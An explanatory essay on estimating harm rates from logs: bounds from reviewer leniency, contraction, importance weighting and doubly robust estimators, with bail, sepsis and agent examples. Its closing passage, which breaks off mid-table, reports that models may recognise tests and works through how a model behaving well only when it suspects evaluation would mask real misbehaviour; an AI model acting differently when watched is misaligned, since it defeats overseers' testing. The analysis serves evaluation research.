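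In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) prove that intersecting the reviewers' bounds gives the narrowest range possible without further assumptions. Their bounds can also include a stated limit on each request's risk. For example, if nobody could know enough about a request to put its chance of harm above 50%, at most about 25 of A's 50 blocked requests would be harmful, and the upper bound would fall from 7.8% to 5.3%.

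These figures ignore sampling error, and including it widens A's range to about 1.9% to 9.6%. The combined range also tends to be too narrow, because it uses the highest of ten lower bounds and the lowest of ten upper bounds, which may be extreme partly by chance. To correct for this, the calculation has to allow for all ten comparisons at once.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) compares bail judges in New York City to bound the share of defendants who would miss court or face a new arrest if judges released everyone. For Black defendants, the range is 22.9–53.2% using only the overall averages. Comparing judges narrows it to 32.3–43.5%, or 29.2–49.1% with sampling error. For white defendants, the range narrows from 20.6–44.1% to 28.1–39.2%, or 23.4–41.9% with sampling error.

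Earlier studies produced single estimates by fitting a line or curve to the judges' results and extending it to a release rate of 100%. Kolesár and colleagues repeated this with three types of fit and got estimates of 40.0% to 43.6% for Black defendants. The highest is just above the upper bound of 43.5%, and the other two are within the bounds. All three depend on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judge, where there are no data.

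Many studies of judges also assume monotonicity in a different sense from the one used for the deleted file. They assume that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. Reviewers A and B seem to violate this assumption. If A would allow everything B would allow, A should have let through at least as many harmful requests, but A let through 28 and B 35. A gap that small could be chance, but statistical tests often reject the assumption for real judges and prosecutors. Fortunately, Kolesár and colleagues prove that this assumption would not narrow the bounds when the outcome under one decision is already known, as it is for a jailed defendant, who can't miss court, and a blocked command, which can't do harm.

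### Contraction

A company may care less about the overall harm rate than about whether a program would choose better than its reviewers. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this called contraction, which starts from the most lenient reviewer's decisions and only ever blocks more. Suppose the company wants to compare a risk-scoring program with reviewer C, who allows 75% of requests:

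1. Take the 1,000 requests that went to A, the most lenient reviewer. A blocked 50 of them, and these stay blocked.
2. Rank the 950 that A allowed by the program's risk score. Their outcomes are all known.
3. Block the riskiest 200, which leaves 750 allowed, the same share as C.
4. Count the harmful requests among those 750 and divide by 1,000.
5. Compare the result with C's rate.

If the program's 200 blocks include 24 of A's 28 harmful requests, 4 remain, for a rate of 0.4%. C's rate is 0.8%. The program seems to do better, although counts this small could easily differ by chance.

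Contraction requires no guesses about what a blocked request would have done, because it only simulates blocking requests whose outcomes are known. It can't be used to evaluate a program that allows more than 95% of requests, because no reviewer was that lenient. The result also applies only to the program combined with A's 50 blocks. If the program alone would have allowed 30 of those requests, contraction can't show what would have followed.

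### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so "crime" in the study's main results means failing to appear.

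The researchers trained a program on released defendants to predict who would miss court, using their age, current charge and criminal record. They tested it on 110,938 other cases and set aside 203,338 for a later draft. Among the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, the program predicted that 62.6% would miss court if released. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges were therefore releasing many people whose high risk could be predicted from the records.

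This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, since they might have known it and considered jail worse. Differences between judges help separate the two explanations. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency, so Kleinberg and colleagues treated the assignment of judges as random.

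The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had only lowered the level of risk they would accept, their additional detentions could all have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% did. The rest were detentions of lower-risk defendants, whom judges jailed while releasing others with a higher predicted risk.

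Contraction shows how much this mattered. Starting from the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, the researchers detained more people in order of predicted risk:

| | Additional defendants detained, percentage points | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Second-most-lenient judges, actual | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Program, matching the judges' reduction in crime | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| Program, matching the judges' additional detentions | 6.6 | 20.1% |

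Averaged over all four stricter groups, the program needed only 48.2% as many additional detentions to achieve the same reduction in crime.

Random assignment supports this comparison without any guesses about detained defendants. It doesn't show that the program alone produced the result, because the most lenient judges had already detained some people. Those judges may have been unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants whose records looked safe. If so, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested, and a model trained on them would predict too little crime among the people that stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, and its predictions were close to the actual rates.

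The study's best-known result needs more assumptions. In a simulation where the program made every decision, crime fell by 24.7% at the judges' existing release rate, or the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in crime. Unlike contraction, the simulation releases some people whom judges had detained. The researchers filled in those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes no confounding. That assumption fails in an example Kleinberg and colleagues invented, where judges detain every young defendant with a gang tattoo and the records don't mention tattoos. The simulation would give those defendants the lower crime rate of young people without gang tattoos.

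They tested how much this could matter by assuming the worst, that if even the most lenient judges would detain a defendant, that defendant would have missed court. The program still achieved 58.3% of the original gain, a crime reduction of about 14% instead of 24.7%. Much of the benefit remains because most of it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes were known. The 14% still relies on judges seeing similar defendants, and both figures assume that courts would always follow the program.

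### When reviewer differences give an exact answer

Economists call the assignment of a judge or reviewer an instrument when it changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to such studies, requires that assignment be random and that the decision-maker affect the outcome only through the decision. When many reviewers each handle few cases, their measured leniency is noisy and the standard estimate can be biased. The guide recommends a version that avoids this bias by leaving out each case when measuring its reviewer's leniency.

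Even a perfect instrument doesn't necessarily reveal the overall harm rate. Chen and colleagues give a formula that does so under one more assumption. For two reviewers, it divides the difference in harmful requests by the difference in allowed requests. With A and C, that is

(2.8% − 0.8%) / (95% − 75%) = 10%

But A's results showed that the overall rate can't be above 7.8%, so, sampling error aside, the extra assumption must be false for this log. It requires the requests on which reviewers differ to be, on average, no riskier than requests in general. This is usually false of competent reviewers, because they all allow the obviously safe commands and differ over the doubtful ones. If C blocks everything that A blocks, the 10% is a sound estimate for the 200 additional requests that A allowed, but it is weak evidence about the other 800.

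The assumption holds if the records contain everything that predicts harm, or if the private information that influences reviewers' decisions is unrelated to harm. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real uses and recommend bounds instead. They compared the two approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the loans those officers refused. Classifiers trained with the bounds did better than those trained with the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's assumption was true. This is probably because the formula divides by a small difference that is hard to estimate.

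Whether we can answer a question with an instrument also depends on how the question is worded. "What if all our reviewers were as lenient as A?" could mean sending every request to A. In that case, 2.8% of requests would do harm, the same rate as A's now, provided A reviewed ten times as many requests in the same way. It could also mean telling the other reviewers to allow 95% of requests. That question is much harder to answer, because nobody knows which of its 250 blocked requests C would then allow.

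Kolesár and colleagues found how large this difference can be in the New York data. If the most lenient tenth of judges heard every case, about 53% of the additional Black defendants released would commit misconduct. If the other judges instead had to match the lenient judges' release rate, the data are consistent with any misconduct rate from 0% to 100%, because the newly released defendants might be people whom no judge had released.

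Assuming a limit on how often judges disagree narrowed that range to between 45% and 58%, before sampling error. The limit was based on rulings by appeal judges in São Paulo who heard the same cases, and it allowed stricter judges to reject at most 2.5% of the defendants whom lenient judges would release. But judges on a panel may influence each other, so they could disagree less than judges working alone. A company can measure disagreement among its own reviewers by having two of them assess the same requests separately.

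### Treating agreement as an answer

Reviewer differences can't help with requests that every reviewer blocks, and these may be the most important ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in the missing outcome as bad when experts consistently reject that kind of case. In the agent log, this method would label a command harmful if all ten reviewers would almost certainly block it.

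This is reasonable when experts agree because they know something. A doctor doesn't need a trial to learn that a patient with a severed artery needs treatment. The New York study offers some support for trusting what judges have in common. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions, then used it to choose defendants for release, starting with those judges were most likely to release. The program did much better than the judges, which suggests that their individual departures from the common pattern were mostly noise.

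The same study also shows why agreement isn't enough. Strict and lenient judges seemed to rank defendants similarly on their recorded characteristics, yet all of them released many high-risk people and detained many low-risk ones. Experts who share a mistaken belief will agree, so filling in outcomes from their agreement records that belief as data, and a program trained on those labels would then appear to confirm it.

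Suppose 300 of the 2,000 blocked requests mention a production server, and company policy requires reviewers to block all of them. The agreement method would count all 300 as harmful, even if most were harmless status checks. If the true harm rate were 12%, only 36 would be harmful. Using several AI models as reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Auditing a random sample of even 50 of the 300 would be more informative than adding any number of reviewers who follow the same policy.

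### What would have to hold for reviewers of AI actions

These results are about judges, doctors and lenders, so applying them to an agent's reviewers rests only on argument. The first requirement is that requests are assigned to reviewers at random. Companies often send difficult requests to senior staff, or let reviewers pick from a queue. If A is lenient because A receives the easy requests, A's range of 2.8% to 7.8% doesn't apply to the other reviewers' requests. Comparing the recorded features of each reviewer's requests can reveal this sorting, but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. A company has an advantage over a court because it can assign requests with a random number generator and keep the record.

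The reviewer must also affect the outcome only through the decision to allow or block. Kolesár and colleagues note that judges can break this rule by setting other conditions, such as fees or the terms of probation. A reviewer can break it by narrowing a command's scope before allowing it, or by adding a warning that the agent reads, so such cases need their own category. If A often makes commands safer before allowing them, A's 28 harmful requests understate the harm the original commands would have done.

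The hardest requirement to meet is that the agent doesn't learn from blocks. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related problem in which people respond to a published scoring rule, while the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it accepts. The rule therefore affects both who applies and whose outcomes are visible. An agent could respond within minutes by rewording a blocked command and trying again. Strict reviewers would then cause extra requests, some of which may go to lenient reviewers.

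Assigning each whole session to one reviewer prevents a blocked command from moving to someone else. The first request in each session is then comparable across reviewers, as long as the agent carries no memory between sessions and can't tell who is reviewing. Later requests aren't comparable, because they depend on what the reviewer did earlier. The company can still compare total harm per session, which shows what would happen if A reviewed every session, but it can't treat each request as a separate experiment.

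When a single automated reviewer applies a fixed rule, there are no differences between reviewers to compare. The company can create variation by randomly using a more lenient threshold in a small share of sessions. Requests that fall between the two thresholds then run in those sessions, so the company can observe their outcomes. Requests above both thresholds never run, so the company still needs a sandbox to learn about them.

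## Using logs from one model to judge another

So far the agent has stayed the same and only the reviewers' decisions have varied. But companies also replace their agents, and then want to know how the new one would have done on the old one's work. Re-running the new agent on saved contexts shows which action it would choose next, but not what that action would have led to, because the log contains only the consequences of the old agent's actions.

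Off-policy evaluation uses the logged consequences of one agent's actions to estimate how a new agent would have performed. Each agent is treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The estimate is a rate over many runs and doesn't establish what the new agent would have done in one particular run.

### Three ways to make the estimate

Suppose each run contains one choice between a risky step and a safe one. The old agent takes the risky step 10% of the time, and the new one would take it 30% of the time. Harm follows 20% of risky steps and 1% of safe ones, whichever agent takes them. A log of 1,000 runs by the old agent would contain about 29 harmful results, a rate of 2.9%.

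Importance weighting counts each logged run more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the new agent would have acted that way:

weight w = new agent's probability of the logged action / old agent's probability of it

estimate = the sum of w × Y over all runs, divided by the number of runs

Here Y is 1 if the run ended in harm and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Logged runs | Harmful | Weight | Harmful, after weighting |
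|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 20 | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 60 |
| Safe | 900 | 9 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 | | 67 |

The estimate for the new agent is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%. This method doesn't require a theory of what causes harm, but it requires the correct probabilities for both agents. It also requires overlap, meaning that the old agent sometimes took the actions the new agent would take, because weighting the logs can't account for actions that don't appear in them.

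The alternative is to fit an outcome model, which predicts the chance of harm q(x, a) after action a in situation x. For each logged situation, one averages the predictions over the actions the new agent might take:

estimate = the average over situations of Σₐ (new agent's probability of a) × q(x, a)

In the example, that is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, which again gives 6.7%. This method doesn't need the old agent's probabilities, but its predictions have to be right for the actions the new agent favors, which may be rare in the log. An outcome model will also produce an estimate for an action nobody has tried.

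The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

estimate = outcome-model estimate + the average of w × (Y − q(x, a)) over the logged runs

Suppose the model wrongly predicts harm after only 10% of risky steps. Its predictions alone would give an estimate of 3.7%. But 20 of the 100 logged risky steps led to harm, 10 more than the model predicted. Those 10 each have a weight of 3, so they add 3 percentage points and bring the estimate back to 6.7%.

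Now suppose the model is right, but the company believes that the old agent took the risky step 20% of the time instead of 10%. Importance weighting alone would give 3.8%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 6.7%, because the model's errors average out to zero even with the wrong weights. With both mistakes, it gives 5.2%. So the doubly robust estimate is still right when either the model or the weights are wrong, but not when both are.

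All three estimators assume that the tasks and the environment stay the same and that there is no confounding. Rawat points out that "off-policy" means only that one rule produced the data and another is under study, so the term does not imply any of these assumptions.

### How long runs use up the data

Weighting costs precision even when every assumption holds. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives as

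effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one run has nearly all the weight. In the example it is 1,000² / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.78²), or about 692.

Even that overstates the precision here. The formula leaves out outcomes, so it is a good guide to precision only if outcomes have little to do with the weights. In this log, most of the harm is in the runs with a weight of 3, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 345 real runs of the new agent, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 9%.

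The loss grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a run has ten of them and its outcome appears only at the end, its weight is the product of ten ratios. When the ten choices are independent, each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.44:

| Decisions per run | Effective sample size of 1,000 logged runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 692 |
| 5 | 159 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 20 | less than 1 |

The last figure means that in practice one or two runs would determine the answer. Researchers call this the curse of the horizon.

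Over ten decisions, the new agent would take at least five risky steps in 15% of its runs. The old agent did so in 0.16%, so one or two of the 1,000 logged runs have to represent 15% of the new agent's behavior. If the log contains no such runs, the weights will look more even and the effective sample size will look larger, although the estimate is worse.

Some remedies help a little. If the log records harm after every step, the harm at each step can be weighted using only the ratios up to that step. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. Capping large weights also makes the estimate steadier, but pulls it toward the old agent's results.

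### What is easier with language models

A company with both agents' weights can compute the probability that each agent would have taken a logged action. It gives each model the saved context followed by the action, and reads off the probability of every token. Medical researchers can't compute the probability that a particular doctor would have ordered a particular drug, so they estimate it from other patients' records.

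Confounding is also less of a threat. As with an automatic reviewer, there is none if the log holds everything the agent read.

Overlap depends on how the company ran the old agent. Many developers make an agent always pick its most likely token so that its behavior is easier to reproduce. Such an agent takes one action in each context with probability 1, so its log contains no outcomes for the cases where the new agent would choose differently. A company that expects to replace its agent should let it vary its harmless choices and record the probability of each one.

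The log must also keep the right details, which Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) work out in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Their motivating example is a set of Yahoo news recommendations whose public version reduces 1,193 facts about each user to six numbers. They prove that merging different situations into one record is safe only if the importance weights are the same in all of them. Otherwise, the records may not determine the answer, however many there are.

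In the running example, suppose half the tasks involve test folders, where the risky step never does harm, and half involve live folders, where it does harm 40% of the time. The old agent took the risky step 10% of the time in both. One candidate for the new agent would take it in 50% of test tasks and 10% of live ones, and another would take it in 10% of test tasks and 50% of live ones. If the log doesn't record which type of folder each task involved, both candidates get the same estimated harm rate of 6.7%, although their true rates are 2.7% and 10.7%.

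Confounding can also return when users choose the model themselves, as in the logs that Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. A developer with a difficult codebase may pick a different coding assistant from a developer with an easy one, so a difference in the assistants' success rates may partly reflect the difficulty of the codebases.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine re-running with a small experiment that assigns models at random. The re-runs supply the output each model would have produced, and the experiment measures how people judge such outputs when they haven't chosen the model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough, and that the big log only makes the estimate more precise. The proof covers a single reply from a model without memory, so it doesn't extend to an agent working through a long task.

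### What is harder

An agent can delete a folder with several commands, or write a short program that does it. A language model gives the probability of a particular string of text, but the company wants the probability of the deletion, which is the sum of the probabilities of every string that would have the same effect. Nobody can list all of those strings. Agents also usually write out their reasoning first, so the probability of each command is itself a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

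Software between the model and its environment can make the mismatch worse. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a logged run in a simulated house. The agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there, so the command was not allowed. The software picked the closest match among the allowed commands and sent the agent to a cabinet. The log records the cabinet as the action, so computing the model's probability of writing "go to cabinet 1" would ignore the fact that the action came from a different command.

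Free text also has far more possible outputs than a log can cover. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had five versions of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and used GPT-5's ratings as the true quality. The task was to say which of two versions was better:

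| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 38% |
| Importance weighting with smoothed weights | 47% |
| New responses, scored by a cheaper model calibrated to GPT-5 | 94.4% |
| Doubly robust, combining new responses with the log | 94.1% |

Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, yet the ranking remained no better than guessing, which would get 50%. Smoothing makes the weights more equal, but it can't add responses that the old version never produced.

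Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking coverage separately. They define a region containing 90% of the new model's responses, based on the probability the new model assigns to the wording, and measure the share of logged responses that fall inside it. For versions that differed meaningfully, that share was only 19% to 49%. They advise against relying on the log alone when the share is below 70%, a threshold they set for detecting small differences with about 5,000 prompts.

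Even the probabilities were unreliable. One version was a clone of the chatbot that had produced the log, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size should have equaled the size of the log. It was only 26% of that. The researchers attribute the gap to their method of obtaining the probabilities, which depends on details of the provider's software.

The experiment favors new responses because a grader can score a chatbot's reply without anyone acting on it. If an agent changes live systems, the company may want to avoid new runs. Landesberg and Narayan think weighting could still work for short outputs, choices among a few tools, and a new model that is almost the same as the old one.

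### Lessons from intensive care

Medical researchers have tried for years to evaluate long sequences of decisions, and we can learn from their mistakes. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a doctor chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure, for 25 possible treatments. The researchers trained a program to choose among these treatments and tried to estimate how many patients would survive if doctors followed it.

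The program always recommended a single treatment, so a patient's record counted only if the doctor had made the recommended choice every time. About 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data qualified. They stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the doctor and the program fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment matched every choice for only 167 patients.

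With so few matches, a bad policy can look good. Never giving fluids or the drug scored best under one estimator. The only patients who matched that policy were those who had received neither, and they were at low risk to begin with. Correct weights would have counted each very ill untreated patient many times, but the data contained none.

A company could make the same mistake if it used an old agent's logs to judge a new agent that never edits files. The old agent's runs without edits were probably the trivial ones, so the new agent would appear both safe and successful.

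Leaving out severity has a similar effect even when there are plenty of matches. Suppose an old agent handled 1,000 complex tasks and 1,000 simple ones. It asked a person for approval on 90% of the complex tasks and 10% of the simple ones. Suppose too that asking made no difference, and that 10% of complex tasks and 1% of simple ones ended in harm either way:

| | Complex tasks (harmful) | Simple tasks (harmful) | Harm rate |
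|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 900 (90) | 100 (1) | 9.1% |
| Agent did not ask | 100 (10) | 900 (9) | 1.9% |

If the log doesn't record task complexity, a new agent that never asks for approval appears to have a harm rate of 1.9%, when the true rate is 5.5%. Asking for approval, like intensive treatment, looks dangerous because it is more common in difficult cases. If the log does record complexity, weighting each complex task without a request by 10 and each simple one by 1.11 gives the correct estimate of 5.5%.

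Gottesman and colleagues also warn against a simpler check that other researchers had used, seeing whether patients did best when their doctors' treatment happened to match the program's recommendations. They did, but policies of random treatment and no treatment gave much the same pattern. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap between the actual dose and almost any recommended dose indicates a sicker patient. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* similarly cautions that patients whose treatment agreed with its program may have stayed well more often because they were receiving better care in general.

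Incomplete records are another problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) examines the first 48 hours of sepsis treatment and finds that about 72% of patients lack a full record because they died or left intensive care early, neither of which happens at random. Agent logs have the same gap when a user stops a run that is going badly.

### A language model that recommends treatment

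Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, return to the same problem with a language model as the new policy. They let the model write only two digits, each giving the level of one treatment, so every combination has a single wording and they can calculate the exact probability of all 25. The language model learned to imitate doctors. The system draws eight suggestions from it and picks one with the help of a separate program that estimates each treatment's long-term value.

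They evaluated the system on 500 patients it had not seen, scoring survival as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for longer stays:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Outcome model alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Program that ranks treatments by estimated value | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
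| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The language model appears to beat the doctors by 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. But the weights leave an effective sample size of 1.9 patients, and the researchers had to cap 47% of the individual ratios. One score, −1.498, is impossible on this scale. For two of the policies, some estimators give a positive score and others a negative one.

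Converting the scores into deaths gives another reason for doubt. In the test data, 15% of patients died. If the average length of stay were unchanged, a score of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% would have died. Better doses of two treatments seem unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths. Gottesman and colleagues did a similar calculation and found that their outcome model's estimate was too high to explain even with no deaths, unless patients also left intensive care much sooner.

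The interval is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from training the models. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues kept the new policies close enough to the doctors' to avoid extreme weights. The apparent advantage there was 0.058, with an interval that included zero. They describe their results as estimates under a stated procedure and do not claim to have shown a reduction in deaths.

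A simple program that only imitated the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500, because small differences at each step multiplied over the patient's stay. This is perhaps the most useful result for someone with agent logs, since a new agent that seems close to the old one may still be too different to judge using the old agent's log.

### Learning a simulator from the log

Another approach uses the log to train a world model, which predicts what the environment will return after each action. The new agent then works inside the simulation, so there are no weights to multiply. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* does this for language-model agents with a system called ADWM.

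ADWM compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. To predict the next observation, it starts from random numbers and refines them in 50 steps, taking into account the agent's action and the history. A small adapter turns the result into a form the agent's language model can read. The agent then picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until ADWM predicts that the task is over. Another part of ADWM predicts the score.

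Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested ADWM on four benchmarks: answering questions by searching, doing science exercises in one text world, doing household tasks in another, and buying products on a simulated shopping site. The training logs came from other agents and contained between 256 and 744 runs. To get new agents of different quality, they made existing agents act at random in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their steps. They then compared ADWM's ranking of these versions with the ranking from real runs.

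The average rank correlation over six sets of agents was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Weighted importance sampling came next with 0.48, and the doubly robust estimator had −0.15. In the weighting methods, the likelihood ratios for whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Some doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10²⁰, even though the score can't exceed 1.

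However, ADWM's estimates of the scores themselves were far too high:

| Benchmark | True score, no random steps | ADWM's estimate | True score, all steps random | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld (science) | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld (household), later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

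On the household tasks, an agent that acted at random never succeeded in reality but scored 0.778 in the simulation. Successful runs were rare, so the researchers showed the system each one five times during training, which probably contributed to the inflated score. A company couldn't use these numbers to say how often a new agent would fail.

The rankings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the comparisons test only whether an agent gets worse as it acts more randomly. One baseline originally scored about 0.9 on every set because its formula subtracts more as randomness increases. The researchers corrected this, but it shows that a method can do well on the test with little information about the agent. Five of the six sets also contain only five versions each. For one set of household agents, the correlation of 0.67 has an interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The remaining set mixes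 versions of two different agents, which is closer to a company's real question, and ADWM's correlation there was 0.81.

ADWM also has a conceptual problem, because it steers its predictions toward observations that would make the new agent's later actions more probable. In a real environment, the next web page depends on the actions taken so far, not on which agent took them. The steering improved the ranking on the shopping site, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30, but it makes the system harder to interpret as a simulation.

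A company also can't tell from the training process whether such a simulator is good enough. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well ADWM fit held-out logs and how accurate its evaluations were. They suggest using ADWM to narrow a list of candidates, then testing the best ones with a small number of real runs.

### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied weighting to conversations between seven students and a language model that could search the web, run code and send emails. The students discussed their fitness data with the model and rated 280 of its 350 replies.

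Ozolcer and Bae reduced each reply to two choices rather than evaluating it whole: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. They also evaluated each turn separately, which avoids multiplying weights across a conversation. This means the results don't show how a different policy would change later turns, and they make no claim about that.

On the researchers' combined measure of tool success, engagement and satisfaction, a policy of always using a tool scored 0.304 (interval 0.001 to 0.524) and a policy of never using one scored 0.044 (interval −0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking also depends on how the parts of the measure are weighted. When the researchers left out satisfaction and weighted the other parts equally, never using a tool scored higher, at 0.328 compared with 0.229.

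The average also hid large differences between users. The researchers split them by how well they understood health information and how confident they were in their own abilities. For confident users with low health literacy, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. For unconfident users with high literacy, it raised it by about 0.5. But with seven people in four groups, at least one group contained a single person, so these differences may be between individuals rather than types of user.

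The study sets a good example in how it reports diagnostics. The researchers capped importance weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, so extreme weights were not the main problem. Users rated 80% of replies, and a model could partly predict which replies they would rate, so the researchers adjusted for the missing ratings.

The most worrying diagnostic is the accuracy of the old policy's probabilities, which the researchers estimated from the log instead of computing from the language model. The estimates for tool use were off by an average of about 16 percentage points. If the coach used a tool 14% of the time in some situation but the estimate was 30%, the weight for a policy that always uses one would be 3.3 instead of 7.1.

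### Checks before believing an estimate

1. **Evaluate the old agent on its own log.** Every weight should be 1 and the estimate should match the recorded rate. If they don't, the probabilities are wrong or the saved contexts are incomplete.
2. **Average the new agent's weights.** They should average about 1, as they do in the example with one decision. If the new agent would do something the old one never did in 20% of situations, the average will be about 0.8. In long runs, a low average can also mean that the log lacks the rare runs that should have had huge weights.
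3. **Report the effective sample size and the largest weight.** *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends giving the effective sample size with every such estimate, and having a policy abstain in situations the records don't cover. It adds that these are general principles which nobody has yet tested in its own field, the use of mechanical heart pumps.
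4. **Read the runs with the most weight.** If they are much shorter or easier than the rest, the estimate describes the new agent on short, easy tasks.
5. **Evaluate agents that ought to fail.** Include one that acts at random and one that does nothing. If either looks good, the same flaw may be flattering the new agent.
6. **Predict a result that is already known.** If the company has real outcomes from a third agent, it can estimate them from the old log and compare. This is the only check here that tests the whole procedure, and it is most convincing when the third agent differs from the old one about as much as the new one does.
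7. **Compare the estimators.** If they disagree about which agent is better, the log hasn't settled the question. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the doubly robust estimator contains the outcome model and shares its errors when the weights carry little information.
8. **Look for missing causes.** People who know the system should list anything that could have influenced both the agent's action and the outcome, and confirm that the log contains it. If something is missing, the company can put bounds on the answer, as with the blocked requests.

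If an estimate fails these checks, collecting more of the same logs may not help. The company could instead give the new agent a small, random share of the tasks where a mistake would be tolerable. With 300 such runs, a true harm rate of 6.7% would produce about 20 harmful results, and the 95% interval for the estimated rate would be roughly 4% to 10%. That is nearly as precise as the estimate from 1,000 logged runs with one decision each, and the precision doesn't depend on how many decisions a run contains.

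## When being tested changes the behaviour

Before a release, nearly all the evidence about how a model would behave with real users comes from tests. Predicting its behaviour in real use from those tests is like judging a new agent from an old agent's log, except that the setting changes instead of the agent. Overlap is again the requirement most likely to fail. It fails if the model can always tell a test from real use, because then no test run shows what the model does when it takes the situation to be real.

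A model learns about its setting only through the text it receives. If a test reproduced a real context exactly, each possible reply would be as likely as in real use. This is partly why Williams and colleagues continue real conversations instead of inventing new ones. But testing for serious misbehavior requires situations that rarely appear in real logs, so someone has to invent them, and an invented situation can contain signs that it is a test.

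### From a test rate to a rate without suspicion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs.

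Suppose a developer runs a test 10,000 times. The model suspects it is being tested in 9,600 runs, and it misbehaves in 10 of the 10,000, a rate of 0.1%. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, all 10 cases come from the other 400 runs. Its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is therefore 10 in 400, or 2.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 4.5%.

That figure describes only the 400 runs. Applying it to all 10,000 situations requires a further assumption, that the 400 are typical. They may not be. A model is probably more likely to overlook a test when the scenario is dull, and dull scenarios offer fewer chances to do something seriously wrong. The result depends on what the model would have done in the other 9,600 runs if it hadn't suspected anything:

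| Assumed misbehavior in the 9,600 runs, had the model not suspected a test | Rate without suspicion, all 10,000 situations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Same rate as in the 400 (2.5%) | 2.5% |
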